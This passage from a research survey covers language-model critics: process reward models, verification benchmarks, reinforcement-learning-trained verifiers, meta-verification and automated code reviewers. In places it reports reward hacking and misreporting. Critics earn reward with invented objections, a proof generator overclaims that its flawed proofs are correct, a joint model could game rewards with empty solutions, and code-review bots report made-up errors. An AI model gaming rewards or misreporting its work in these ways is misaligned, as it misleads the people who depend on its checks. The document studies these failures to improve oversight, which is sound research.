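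This broad definition of an error also limits how well a model that checks only for correctness can score. *LeanPRM* tested whether four commercial models could find the first error in PRMBench when instructed to label steps as correct or incorrect. All four scored between 47% and 49%, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Lean labels scored 47.4%. Redundant and circular reasoning account for 24% of the cases, and a model looking for false steps would probably mark many of them correct. The low scores therefore don't mean these models miss half of all mathematical errors.

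*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher PRMScore of 74.6 for a trained 14-billion-parameter model. The model writes an analysis of each step and considers whether the step still serves the original problem, which should help it catch redundant steps. Its training data also included some artificial errors. Both features suit PRMBench, so this lead may not carry over to errors that models make naturally.

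### Proofs and harder problems

ProcessBench problems mostly have a short final answer, and the models that wrote its solutions were weak by the standards of 2025. For Hard2Verify, stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote 200 solutions to 80 problems from ten recent competitions. About 78% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. The annotators spent more than 500 hours on the solutions and marked a step wrong if it lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

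Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers. The table gives F1 for locating the first error, the same measure as in ProcessBench.

| Checker | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted reasoning model | Not reported | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted reasoning model | Not reported | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted reasoning model | Not reported | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
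| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted, without long reasoning | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Prompted, without long reasoning | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The best PRM lost more than half its score, but prompted models without long reasoning lost even more. Llama 3.3's F1 and the average of its two accuracies imply that it located only about 1% of the errors while passing about 98% of the correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics in general approved nearly every step. The checkers' ranking also roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a critic needs a certain amount of mathematical knowledge to recognise these errors.

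Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing the PRMs as well below random guessing at locating an error. They assume a random guesser is right half the time on both faulty and correct solutions. But the solutions average about nine steps, and a random guess among nine steps would rarely identify the first wrong one.

When Pandit and colleagues raised the critics' reasoning effort from low to high, F1 for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort answers from the smaller model brought no meaningful improvement. Voting can correct occasional slips, but it helps little when most of the answers miss the same error.

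The PRMs were also trained mainly on problems with short answers, whereas a proof needs each step to be justified. Their low scores could therefore come from unsuitable training data as well as from having to judge without reasoning.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best PRMs now score higher than prompted models that don't use long reasoning, but not higher than the strongest reasoning models. The scores for the commercial models and both versions of Qwen3-4B in this table come from 2026 tests in *LeanPRM*.

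| Checker | Training for checking | Reasons before judging | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Yes | No | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Yes | Yes | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Yes | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | Yes | Yes | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None specifically for this test | Yes | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None specifically for this test | Yes | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None specifically for this test | Yes | 84.7 |
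| Claude Sonnet 5 | None specifically for this test | Yes | 84.9 |

In December 2024, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o beat every PRM in Zheng and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B now scores more than 16 points higher than both. Prompting a reasoning model has also become much more effective. Without any training as a critic, Qwen3-4B slightly outscores Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has almost twice as many parameters.

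None of the 2026 scores matches the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. The two studies used different prompts, so this is weak evidence that o1-mini was a better checker. ProcessBench may also be near its ceiling. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, especially on the harder problems, and the three Claude models score within half a point of one another. Differences of a few points at the top of the table may reflect how strictly a model treats missing justification.

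Unlike ordinary PRMs, GPRM-14B also reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. In one analysis in *GPRM*, giving a checker the later steps reduced how often it identified the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. Much of the gain came because the checker no longer flagged exploratory steps that the solution later used or corrected. The overall benefit on ProcessBench is less clear, since GPRM-4B averaged 74.3, the same as GenPRM-7B, an earlier model that also writes an analysis.

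On Hard2Verify, large prompted models keep a clearer lead. *LeanPRM* measured whether a checker could tell fully correct solutions from faulty ones, averaging its accuracy on the two groups. The four commercial models scored between 81.0% and 86.0%. Qwen3-4B scored 37.1% before training, which is below the 50% a checker would get by approving everything. It scored 63.1% after training on PRM800K and 72.8% after the same amount of training on Lean-labelled proofs. Responses that did not follow the required format counted as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. That cannot explain why the Lean labels did almost ten points better than PRM800K, since both trained models had the same practice with the format.

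## Critics trained to reason before they judge

Most PRMs score steps without reasoning first, and most prompted critics reason without training in finding errors. Since 2025, many researchers have combined the two approaches. They have a model write out a check of a solution that ends with a verdict or the number of the wrong step, then use reinforcement learning to make checks with the correct ending more likely. Training of this kind raised Qwen3-4B's score on ProcessBench from 74.3 to 83.0.

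The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several critiques of the same solution, and a program gives each one a reward r by comparing its ending with a known label. Each critique then gets an advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight critiques reach the right verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0, the two each have an advantage of about 1.73 and the six each have about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution.

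Labels for whole solutions are easy to produce when problems have an answer key, because nobody has to mark the steps. But in *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model trained on an unbalanced mix of right and wrong solutions soon tended to call every solution false. Training it on equal numbers of each solved the problem.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

A reward based only on the verdict does not depend on the text before it. Suppose a critic reads the cosine attempt and objects to step 1, claiming that 568 − 360 is 198. The subtraction in step 1 is correct, and the real error is in step 2. The critic still gets the full reward because it correctly judges the solution to be wrong. GRPO then makes the whole critique more likely, including the false objection.

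Training should favor sound reasoning on average, because it leads to the right verdict more often. But guessing is also right half the time on balanced data, so the reward is weak evidence that any one explanation is sound.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that critics trained by imitation could reach correct verdicts but explain them poorly. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write critiques and kept about 10,000 good ones with correct verdicts. They then used these critiques to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

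Each critic judged its own base model's answers to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the Qwen critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the base model used the critiques to revise its answers, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and their advice was vague.

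Even the 80.6% may be less impressive than it looks. The base model got about 86% of these problems wrong, so if the test had the same share of wrong answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to a repair

RefCritic adds a second reward for critiques that help the generator. When the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the generator writes eight revisions based on its advice, and the critic earns the share of them that reach the right answer. The total is

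verdict reward + λ × share of successful revisions,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With λ = 1, a correct rejection that leads to three successful revisions out of eight earns 1.375. Revisions are expensive to generate, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on the verdict alone (λ = 0) and then for 300 steps on both.

A control run rewarded only the verdict during its last 300 steps. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after one round of critique and revision.

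| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| The same model, prompted | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then 600 steps, verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then 300 more steps, verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or 300 more steps, both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The repair reward added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the same amount of extra training on verdicts. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, though not necessarily because it produced better explanations. The generator revises only the answers that the critic rejects, so a critic with better verdicts gets more wrong answers revised and leaves more right ones alone, even if its explanations are no better. For the DeepSeek version, adding the repair reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points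 on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered it on the other two tests.

The repair reward doesn't directly measure whether the critic's objection is true, so a critic could earn it by solving the problem and passing on the answer. Tang and colleagues screened the example critiques for leaked solutions, but the reward includes no penalty for leaks.

On ProcessBench, the Qwen version averaged an F1 of 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the same base model when it was only prompted. The DeepSeek version averaged 77.1, compared with 68.8. Neither version was trained on step labels. They also were not built to output the number of the wrong step, so another model extracted it from each critique.

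Tang and colleagues report that RefCritic does better than methods trained on step labels, but their comparison leaves out a strong one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The row with that label shows 56.5, which is the score of an earlier PRM trained on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B itself averages 73.5, more than RefCritic's Qwen version and less than its DeepSeek version. The PRM in *ScalePRM* scored 67.5, almost the same as RefCritic's Qwen version, which has the same base model.

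During reinforcement learning, the average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen version and from about 3,000 to 8,000 for the DeepSeek version. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each solution. Training encouraged this, but a user could also increase computation in other ways.

The top half of the table also compares self-critique with a trained critic. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained almost nothing from criticising its own answers, but a critic trained from the same model raised its accuracy by 6.8 points on AIME 2025. This fits the view that models lack training in critique. However, a larger model wrote the example critiques, and the later training used an answer key, so the critic may also have learned some mathematics.

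Other researchers supervise the explanation in different ways. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic for code that learns to name the way a program failed, such as a syntax error, a failed assertion or a timeout. Running the program reveals the type of failure, so no person has to label it, but the type doesn't identify the faulty line. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which covers checking images as well as text, reports that rewarding a location in symbolic form worked better than using written explanations. A simple rule can check such a location, which leaves fewer ways to earn the reward without finding the error. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses two stages, as RefCritic does, and warns that rewarding helpful feedback must not erode the critic's ability to tell correct work from incorrect work.

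### Scout: finding the first mistake in an agent's run

An agent working at a computer may take dozens or hundreds of steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter critic that labels every step of such a run. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the computer's response. A step is wrong if the thought or action changes something, was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time, and leads the task away from a solution.

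The agents themselves rarely noticed their first mistake without help. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

The labelled data consists of 2,416 runs on software-repair and command-line tasks. Only about 9% of the 74,739 steps are wrong. The labels come without explanations, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash to write an analysis of every step, regenerating the analysis until its verdicts matched the labels exactly. Starting from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they fine-tuned Scout on 1,904 of these runs and then used GRPO to reward Scout's own analyses.

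The rarity of wrong steps made the reward hard to design. Let Rc be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and Ri the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Requiring every label to be right would give almost no reward on long runs. Averaging Rc and Ri would give 0.5 to an analysis that approves everything. For runs that contain a mistake, Rahman and colleagues therefore used the product:

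reward = 0.7 × Rc × Ri + 0.3 if Scout says that the run contains a mistake

On a run with 27 correct steps and three wrong ones, Scout earns nothing by approving all 30. If it finds one wrong step but also flags three correct ones, it earns 0.7 × (24/27) × (1/3) + 0.3, or about 0.51. The 0.3 matters early in training, when Scout may find no wrong steps in any of its attempts and the product would always be zero. On runs without a mistake, Scout earns the full reward only by approving every step.

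The researchers first tested six large general models on their benchmark, TRAVERSE. In software-repair runs that contained a mistake, the models named the exact first wrong step between 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. In command-line runs, the range was 22.7% to 32.3%, with GPT-5.5 the best. Developers have since released stronger models.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models on 258 runs held out from its training, and that it also did so on scientific tasks, which its training did not include. Some of this advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the faulty software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%, so it was often approximately right.

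They also used each checker to choose among several attempts by an agent at the same task.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| No choice: one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |

Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench, and Gemini 3 Flash by three out of 500 on SWE-bench. Scout was trained on runs from versions of the same two benchmarks, so familiarity with the tasks may have helped it. As with PRMs, success at choosing an attempt is weak evidence of how well Scout locates mistakes.

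In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training it as a critic to detect whether an answer misquotes a table or leaves out values it needed. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the model's average F1 by 8.65 points, to 78.2.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking that the reported problems exist

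In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs, then used it to train a model that writes them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek reasoning model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

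The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues and predicts the score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This has the same weakness as a verdict reward, because the verifier can support the right score with issues that don't exist. Shao and colleagues' remedy is what they call meta-verification, a check of the check. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its grade:

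R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

A verifier that predicts the score perfectly now earns 0 instead of 1 if the meta-verifier gives its analysis 0 because the issues in it are invented.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. Some of the rise could reflect the meta-verifier's own errors, because the verifier was trained to get high grades from it. Independent grading by mathematicians would be better evidence. The grade also covers whether the issues justify the score, so 0.96 is not the rate of real issues, and the share of invented issues before and after is unknown.

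Meta-verification also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported, or 1 if no reported problem held up. The researchers dropped unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling altogether. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give a figure.

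*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies the same idea to a 35-billion-parameter verifier, with a meta-verifier supplying the reward. The system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. It scored 82.1 on the benchmark's main measure, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, but that score reflects both the training and the repeated checking. Repeated checking catches more flaws but also rejects more correct proofs. If the checks were independent and each had a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, eight would catch it 94% of the time. If each also had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, eight would reject about a third of correct proofs.

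### A generator rewarded for judging its own proofs

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. When they prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof once the verifier had identified the problems.

They therefore made an accurate self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis of it in the verifier's format. The verifier scores the proof and also grades the analysis, as a meta-verifier would. The reward is

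R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta),

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's own. With the right format and an R_meta of 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
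| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always does better to admit that a proof has failed than to claim that it is correct. But a correct proof is worth far more than an honest report of a bad one, so the generator does best if it finds and repairs problems before it finishes.

The final generator writes and checks proofs with one set of weights. In the experiments that used the most compute, it started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the top proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, the generator typically identified the real issues in its own proofs.

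A checker can therefore be useful without separate weights at inference time. This is the clearest evidence so far that the first version's overconfidence was not a fixed limit on self-critique. The generator could already repair flaws that the verifier pointed out, so its failures to report them were probably not all due to a lack of mathematical knowledge.

Training still depended on a separate verifier, which supplied every score that the generator learned to predict. The generator's self-assessment is accurate in that it matches the verifier's, so an error that both miss would earn a full reward. The two models are also closely related, since the generator started each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify.

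The experiments also don't show that the final generator checks its own proofs as well as a dedicated verifier would. Showing that would require testing both on the same proofs, with scores from mathematicians. The original contrast between the overconfident generator and the stricter verifier may also reflect more than their different weights, because the generator assessed a proof it had just written in the same response, while the verifier read a finished proof in a new prompt. In the later searches, the generator also checked its proofs in a separate prompt.

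### One model trained to do both jobs

Training one model both to solve problems and to check solutions saves memory, but it can take a lot of computation. If a model writes k solutions to each of N questions and checks every solution m times, it produces N × k × (1 + m) responses. For 1,000 questions, eight solutions and four checks, that is 40,000 responses, compared with 8,000 without the checks. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids the increase by having the model write each solution and its check in a single response. DeepSeek's generator was overconfident in this arrangement before it was rewarded for accuracy.

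Joint training can also reward bad solutions. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a model that learns to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. If training includes pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model can earn a high reward for checking by writing empty solutions, which are easy to reject. The remedy is to train only on pairs with at least one correct solution. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward weights limit the same problem, since a model that writes a worthless proof and assesses it accurately earns at most 0.24.

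In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between a joint model and separate checkers. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique and a score of 1 or 0 after each step of its solution. The model first learned from critiques written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right answer and for judging that answer correctly, but not directly for judging the earlier steps.

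They tested the model on its own solutions to five sets of problems and had seven separate PRMs score the same solutions. The model's average F1 over individual steps was 67.4, compared with 65.9 for the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, even though each PRM used the cut-off that gave it the best score on each set.

This is a striking result for self-critique, but the 1.5-point lead is less secure than it looks. The joint model won on three sets and lost on two, by 7.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.8 on Minerva. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels, which matched a stronger model's about 88% of the time on one of the sets. The solutions also had much shorter steps than most PRMs normally evaluate, so Xu and colleagues caution against reading the result as a direct win over PRMs. They trained the model only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

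The effect of the critique reward is easier to trust because it was measured by comparing versions of the same model. Without the reward, the model flagged 31.6% of wrong steps and accepted 93.9% of correct ones, for an F1 of 46.4. With it, the model flagged 57.3% of wrong steps and accepted 85.1% of correct ones. Even with the reward, the model accepted more than half of its own wrong final answers.

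Training a model only to solve problems may not improve its checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares two copies of each of three models, trained for the same number of steps, one only to solve problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. The checking scores below are for another model's solutions, and the solving scores are averages over six sets of problems.

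| Qwen2.5 model | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The smaller models became much better checkers only when they trained on checking. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference almost disappeared, so it is unclear whether larger models need separate practice as much. All these scores are for yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't measure whether the models could locate an error.

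Learning to check raised solving accuracy about as much as learning to solve did, which is a reason to combine the two. The way they are combined seems to matter, since alternating between periods of solving and checking gave average solving scores 0.9 to 3.1 points higher, depending on the model, than mixing both in every step. Xu and colleagues also alternated, switching every 40 steps, because they expected the two objectives to change the weights in conflicting ways. A separate checker avoids that conflict, if it is real, but none of these experiments compared a joint model with a separate checker given the same starting point, data and computation.

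## False alarms: correct work reported as wrong

Researchers usually train and test critics on sets in which a large share of the solutions are wrong. In everyday use most of the work may be correct, and a critic can then raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Ten faulty solutions in a hundred

Suppose a user has 100 solutions to Olympiad problems, and 10 of them are faulty. The table shows what each checker would report if its accuracy matched what Zheng and colleagues measured on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench.

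| Checker | F1 on the test | Errors located, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Break-even share of faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.9 | 1.8 | 61.3 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 48% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.8 | 6.1 | 40.9 | 43% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 50.7 | 3.6 | 11.4 | 26% |
| o1-mini | 87.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5% |

Skywork-PRM-7B passed only 31.9% of the correct solutions on the test, so it would raise false alarms on about 61 of the 90 correct ones here. It would locate about 2 real errors. The PRM trained on human labels would locate about 4 and raise 11 false alarms, and o1-mini would locate about 8 and raise 4. Each checker would also flag the wrong step in some of the faulty solutions, but the test results don't separate those cases from faulty solutions that the checker passed.

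GPT-4o and the PRM trained on human labels have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o would raise more than three times as many false alarms. F1 weights accuracy on faulty and correct solutions equally, while in this example correct solutions outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

The last column gives the percentage of solutions that must be faulty for a checker to locate as many errors as it raises false alarms. If fewer are faulty, false alarms outnumber located errors. About two-thirds of the OlympiadBench solutions in the test are faulty, so the PRM trained on human labels located about 236 errors there and raised 43 false alarms. If 10% were faulty, the same PRM would raise about three false alarms for every error it located.

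A checker can therefore become less useful as the generator improves. If only one solution in 100 were faulty, o1-mini would have an 80% chance of locating the error but also raise about four false alarms. The errors that a better generator still makes may also be harder to find than those in the test.

### Checking the same work several times

One way to catch more errors is to check a solution repeatedly and reject it if any check finds a problem. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, derive limits on what this achieves. Suppose that each check wrongly rejects good work with probability at most g (for "good") and catches bad work with probability at least b (for "bad"). After m independent checks:

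- bad work survives with probability at most (1 − b)^m
- good work fails at least one check with probability at most mg

Suppose each check of the same 100 solutions catches half of the bad ones (b = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 4% of the good ones (g = 0.04).

| Checks | Bad solutions that survive, out of 10 | Good solutions rejected, out of 90 | Upper limit from mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
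| 2 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 16.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 30.2 | 36 |

The first few checks are worth running if missing an error is a serious problem. Going from five checks to ten catches only 0.3 more bad solutions on average and rejects about 14 more good ones.

The limit on good work holds even when the checks are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The limit on bad work does need independence, and repeated checks by a single model aren't independent, because they use the same weights on the same text and differ only in random sampling. A model that treats the false identity in the cosine attempt as true will probably pass the attempt every time.

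An average catch rate of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance of catching each error, or that it always catches half of the errors and never catches the rest. In the second case, ten checks would leave five bad solutions in the set, the same as one check. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' formula accounts for this, because b has to hold for every piece of bad work. For an error that the model never catches, b is zero and repeating the check doesn't help. Repetition also does less damage to good work if the model rejects the same few good solutions each time, because ten checks then reject no more of them than one.

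In an experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, strict checking did slightly worse than lenient checking. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each task, a critic voted five times on each patch, and head-to-head comparisons chose among the patches that remained. Dropping only the patches that got no votes in favour raised the share of tasks solved from 75.8% to 76.4%. Requiring all five votes gave 76.0%, which is two fewer tasks solved and could easily be chance. But the experiment also understates the harm of strict checking for someone with a single solution, because when a critic rejects one good patch out of eight, another good patch may still be there to choose.

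A majority vote over several critiques rejects less work than a rule that rejects a solution at the first complaint. In ProcessBench, a single answer from Llama 3.1 70B passed only 32.4% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, whereas a vote over eight answers passed 69.9%, probably because the model invented errors at different steps in different attempts and no one step won enough votes. The vote also located slightly more errors, 35.1% against 32.8%. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed fewer correct solutions with voting, 33.9% instead of 46.0%. If a model finds fault with a correct solution in most of its attempts, a vote makes the false alarm more likely. The single answers used greedy decoding and the votes used random sampling, so voting may not explain all of either change.

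### Automated code review

When developers use an automated reviewer, they pay for false alarms with their time. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real bugs found) for higher precision (the share of comments that are right), because they expect developers to stop using a noisy reviewer. They want it to make a comment only when this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

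Suppose, to use invented numbers, that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If catching the flaw would save only 12 minutes, the chance has to be above 88%, so a comment on a minor flaw may not be worth making even if it turns out to be right.

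Trębacz and colleagues accept an oversensitive checker when it scores a model's code automatically during training, because no person has to read the errors it reports. They train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% weren't necessarily false alarms, because a developer may agree with a comment but decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. Developers may also follow bad suggestions, so some of the 52.7% may have been false alarms.

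Older tools did much worse on a similar measure. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected comments that 16 automated tools made on proposed code changes on GitHub. Only four tools had enough suitable comments to compare with human reviewers. Developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of those four tools' comments, compared with 60% of comments from people on the same projects. The tools relied on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

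Part of the difference came from comments that asked for nothing specific. Language models classified about 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool as summaries or vague advice, such as a suggestion to test thoroughly. When these comments are excluded, developers acted on about a quarter of the best tool's comments and three-quarters of the human ones. Sun and colleagues counted a comment as valid if it was specific enough to act on, without judging whether it was true, so their results do not give a false-alarm rate either.

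Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, come closer to measuring false alarms because they read developers' replies. They studied 54,713 comments by three newer reviewers on Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These shares look far better than those for the older tools, but developers can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing the code.

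The researchers then examined 470 unresolved comments that had drawn a reply from the person who submitted the code:

| What the reply showed | Comments |
|---|---|
| The developer accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 114 |
| The code was a deliberate choice | 112 |
| The comment was wrong about the code or reported a problem that did not exist | 63 |
| The comment relied on something made up | 4 |
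| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| Other replies, such as disagreement, postponement or delegation | 165 |

In one case, a reviewer warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that the project needed, but those steps had never existed. In another, it complained about the grammar of a message that was correct. Cynthia and colleagues count 67 comments as incorrect, or 14% of the sample. Adding the 12 comments about problems that the code already handled would bring the share to 17%. Of the 112 comments about deliberate choices, 37 concerned behaviour that developers said was correct and intended, and a user would probably regard these as false alarms too.

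These shares can't be applied to all 54,713 comments. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got any reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a comment that annoys them. Cynthia and colleagues also describe incorrect suggestions as more common for Codex, but by their counts these make up 14% of all sampled comments from Copilot, 14% from Cursor and 16% from Codex, which is no real difference given that only 12 Codex comments were incorrect.

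Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 98 abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, no more than about 30% of the comments counted as useful, meaning that they contained keywords for serious matters such as crashes, security or performance. This measures what a comment is about more than whether the problem exists, so a comment about an invented crash could count as useful. They also didn't apply the measure to pull requests that developers accepted, so they can't show that noisy comments led to the others being abandoned.

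### How often critics invent errors

Fully correct work gives the cleanest measurement of false alarms because every error reported in it is a false alarm. Among the correct OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, o1-mini reported an error in 4.4%, GPT-4o in 41.6% and Llama 3.1 8B in 98.5%. The rates vary so widely that a single general rate for language models would be of little use.

Jin and Chen found that the five models they tested often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and they warn that a model's explanation may not faithfully justify its verdict. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports the same tendency, but the two papers share much of their wording, so they are better treated as one line of evidence.

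*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examines why models rejected correct code. In 33% of the cases examined, the model hallucinated, either objecting to statements that were not in the code or complaining that the program lacked something it had. In another 19%, it misread the code. Some of the remaining complaints concerned parts of Java's standard library that were not visible in the code. These percentages are shares of the mistaken rejections, not the rate at which models reject correct code.

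A critic can also report false errors in work that has real ones. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without a reference answer, listed the errors in 85 faulty solutions by a smaller model, reading each solution up to several different points. Qwen3-8B, which had the reference answer, then judged every listed error. It rejected 19% to 27% of them, depending on how often the critic could finish the problem correctly from the point where it had stopped reading.

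The critic's complaints were valid about as often where it could rarely finish the problem (73%) as where it usually could (74%). So, at least for this critic, inventing errors may have little to do with being unable to solve the problem. But another model judged the complaints, and it accepted restatements and consequences of earlier errors as valid, so the share that identified a new mistake was lower.

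No published study appears to have measured whether self-critique produces more false alarms than a separate critic does on the same correct work. The four explanations of the self-critique gap don't predict the answer, because models should raise fewer false alarms on their own work if they are lenient toward it, but may raise more if they lack training in critique.

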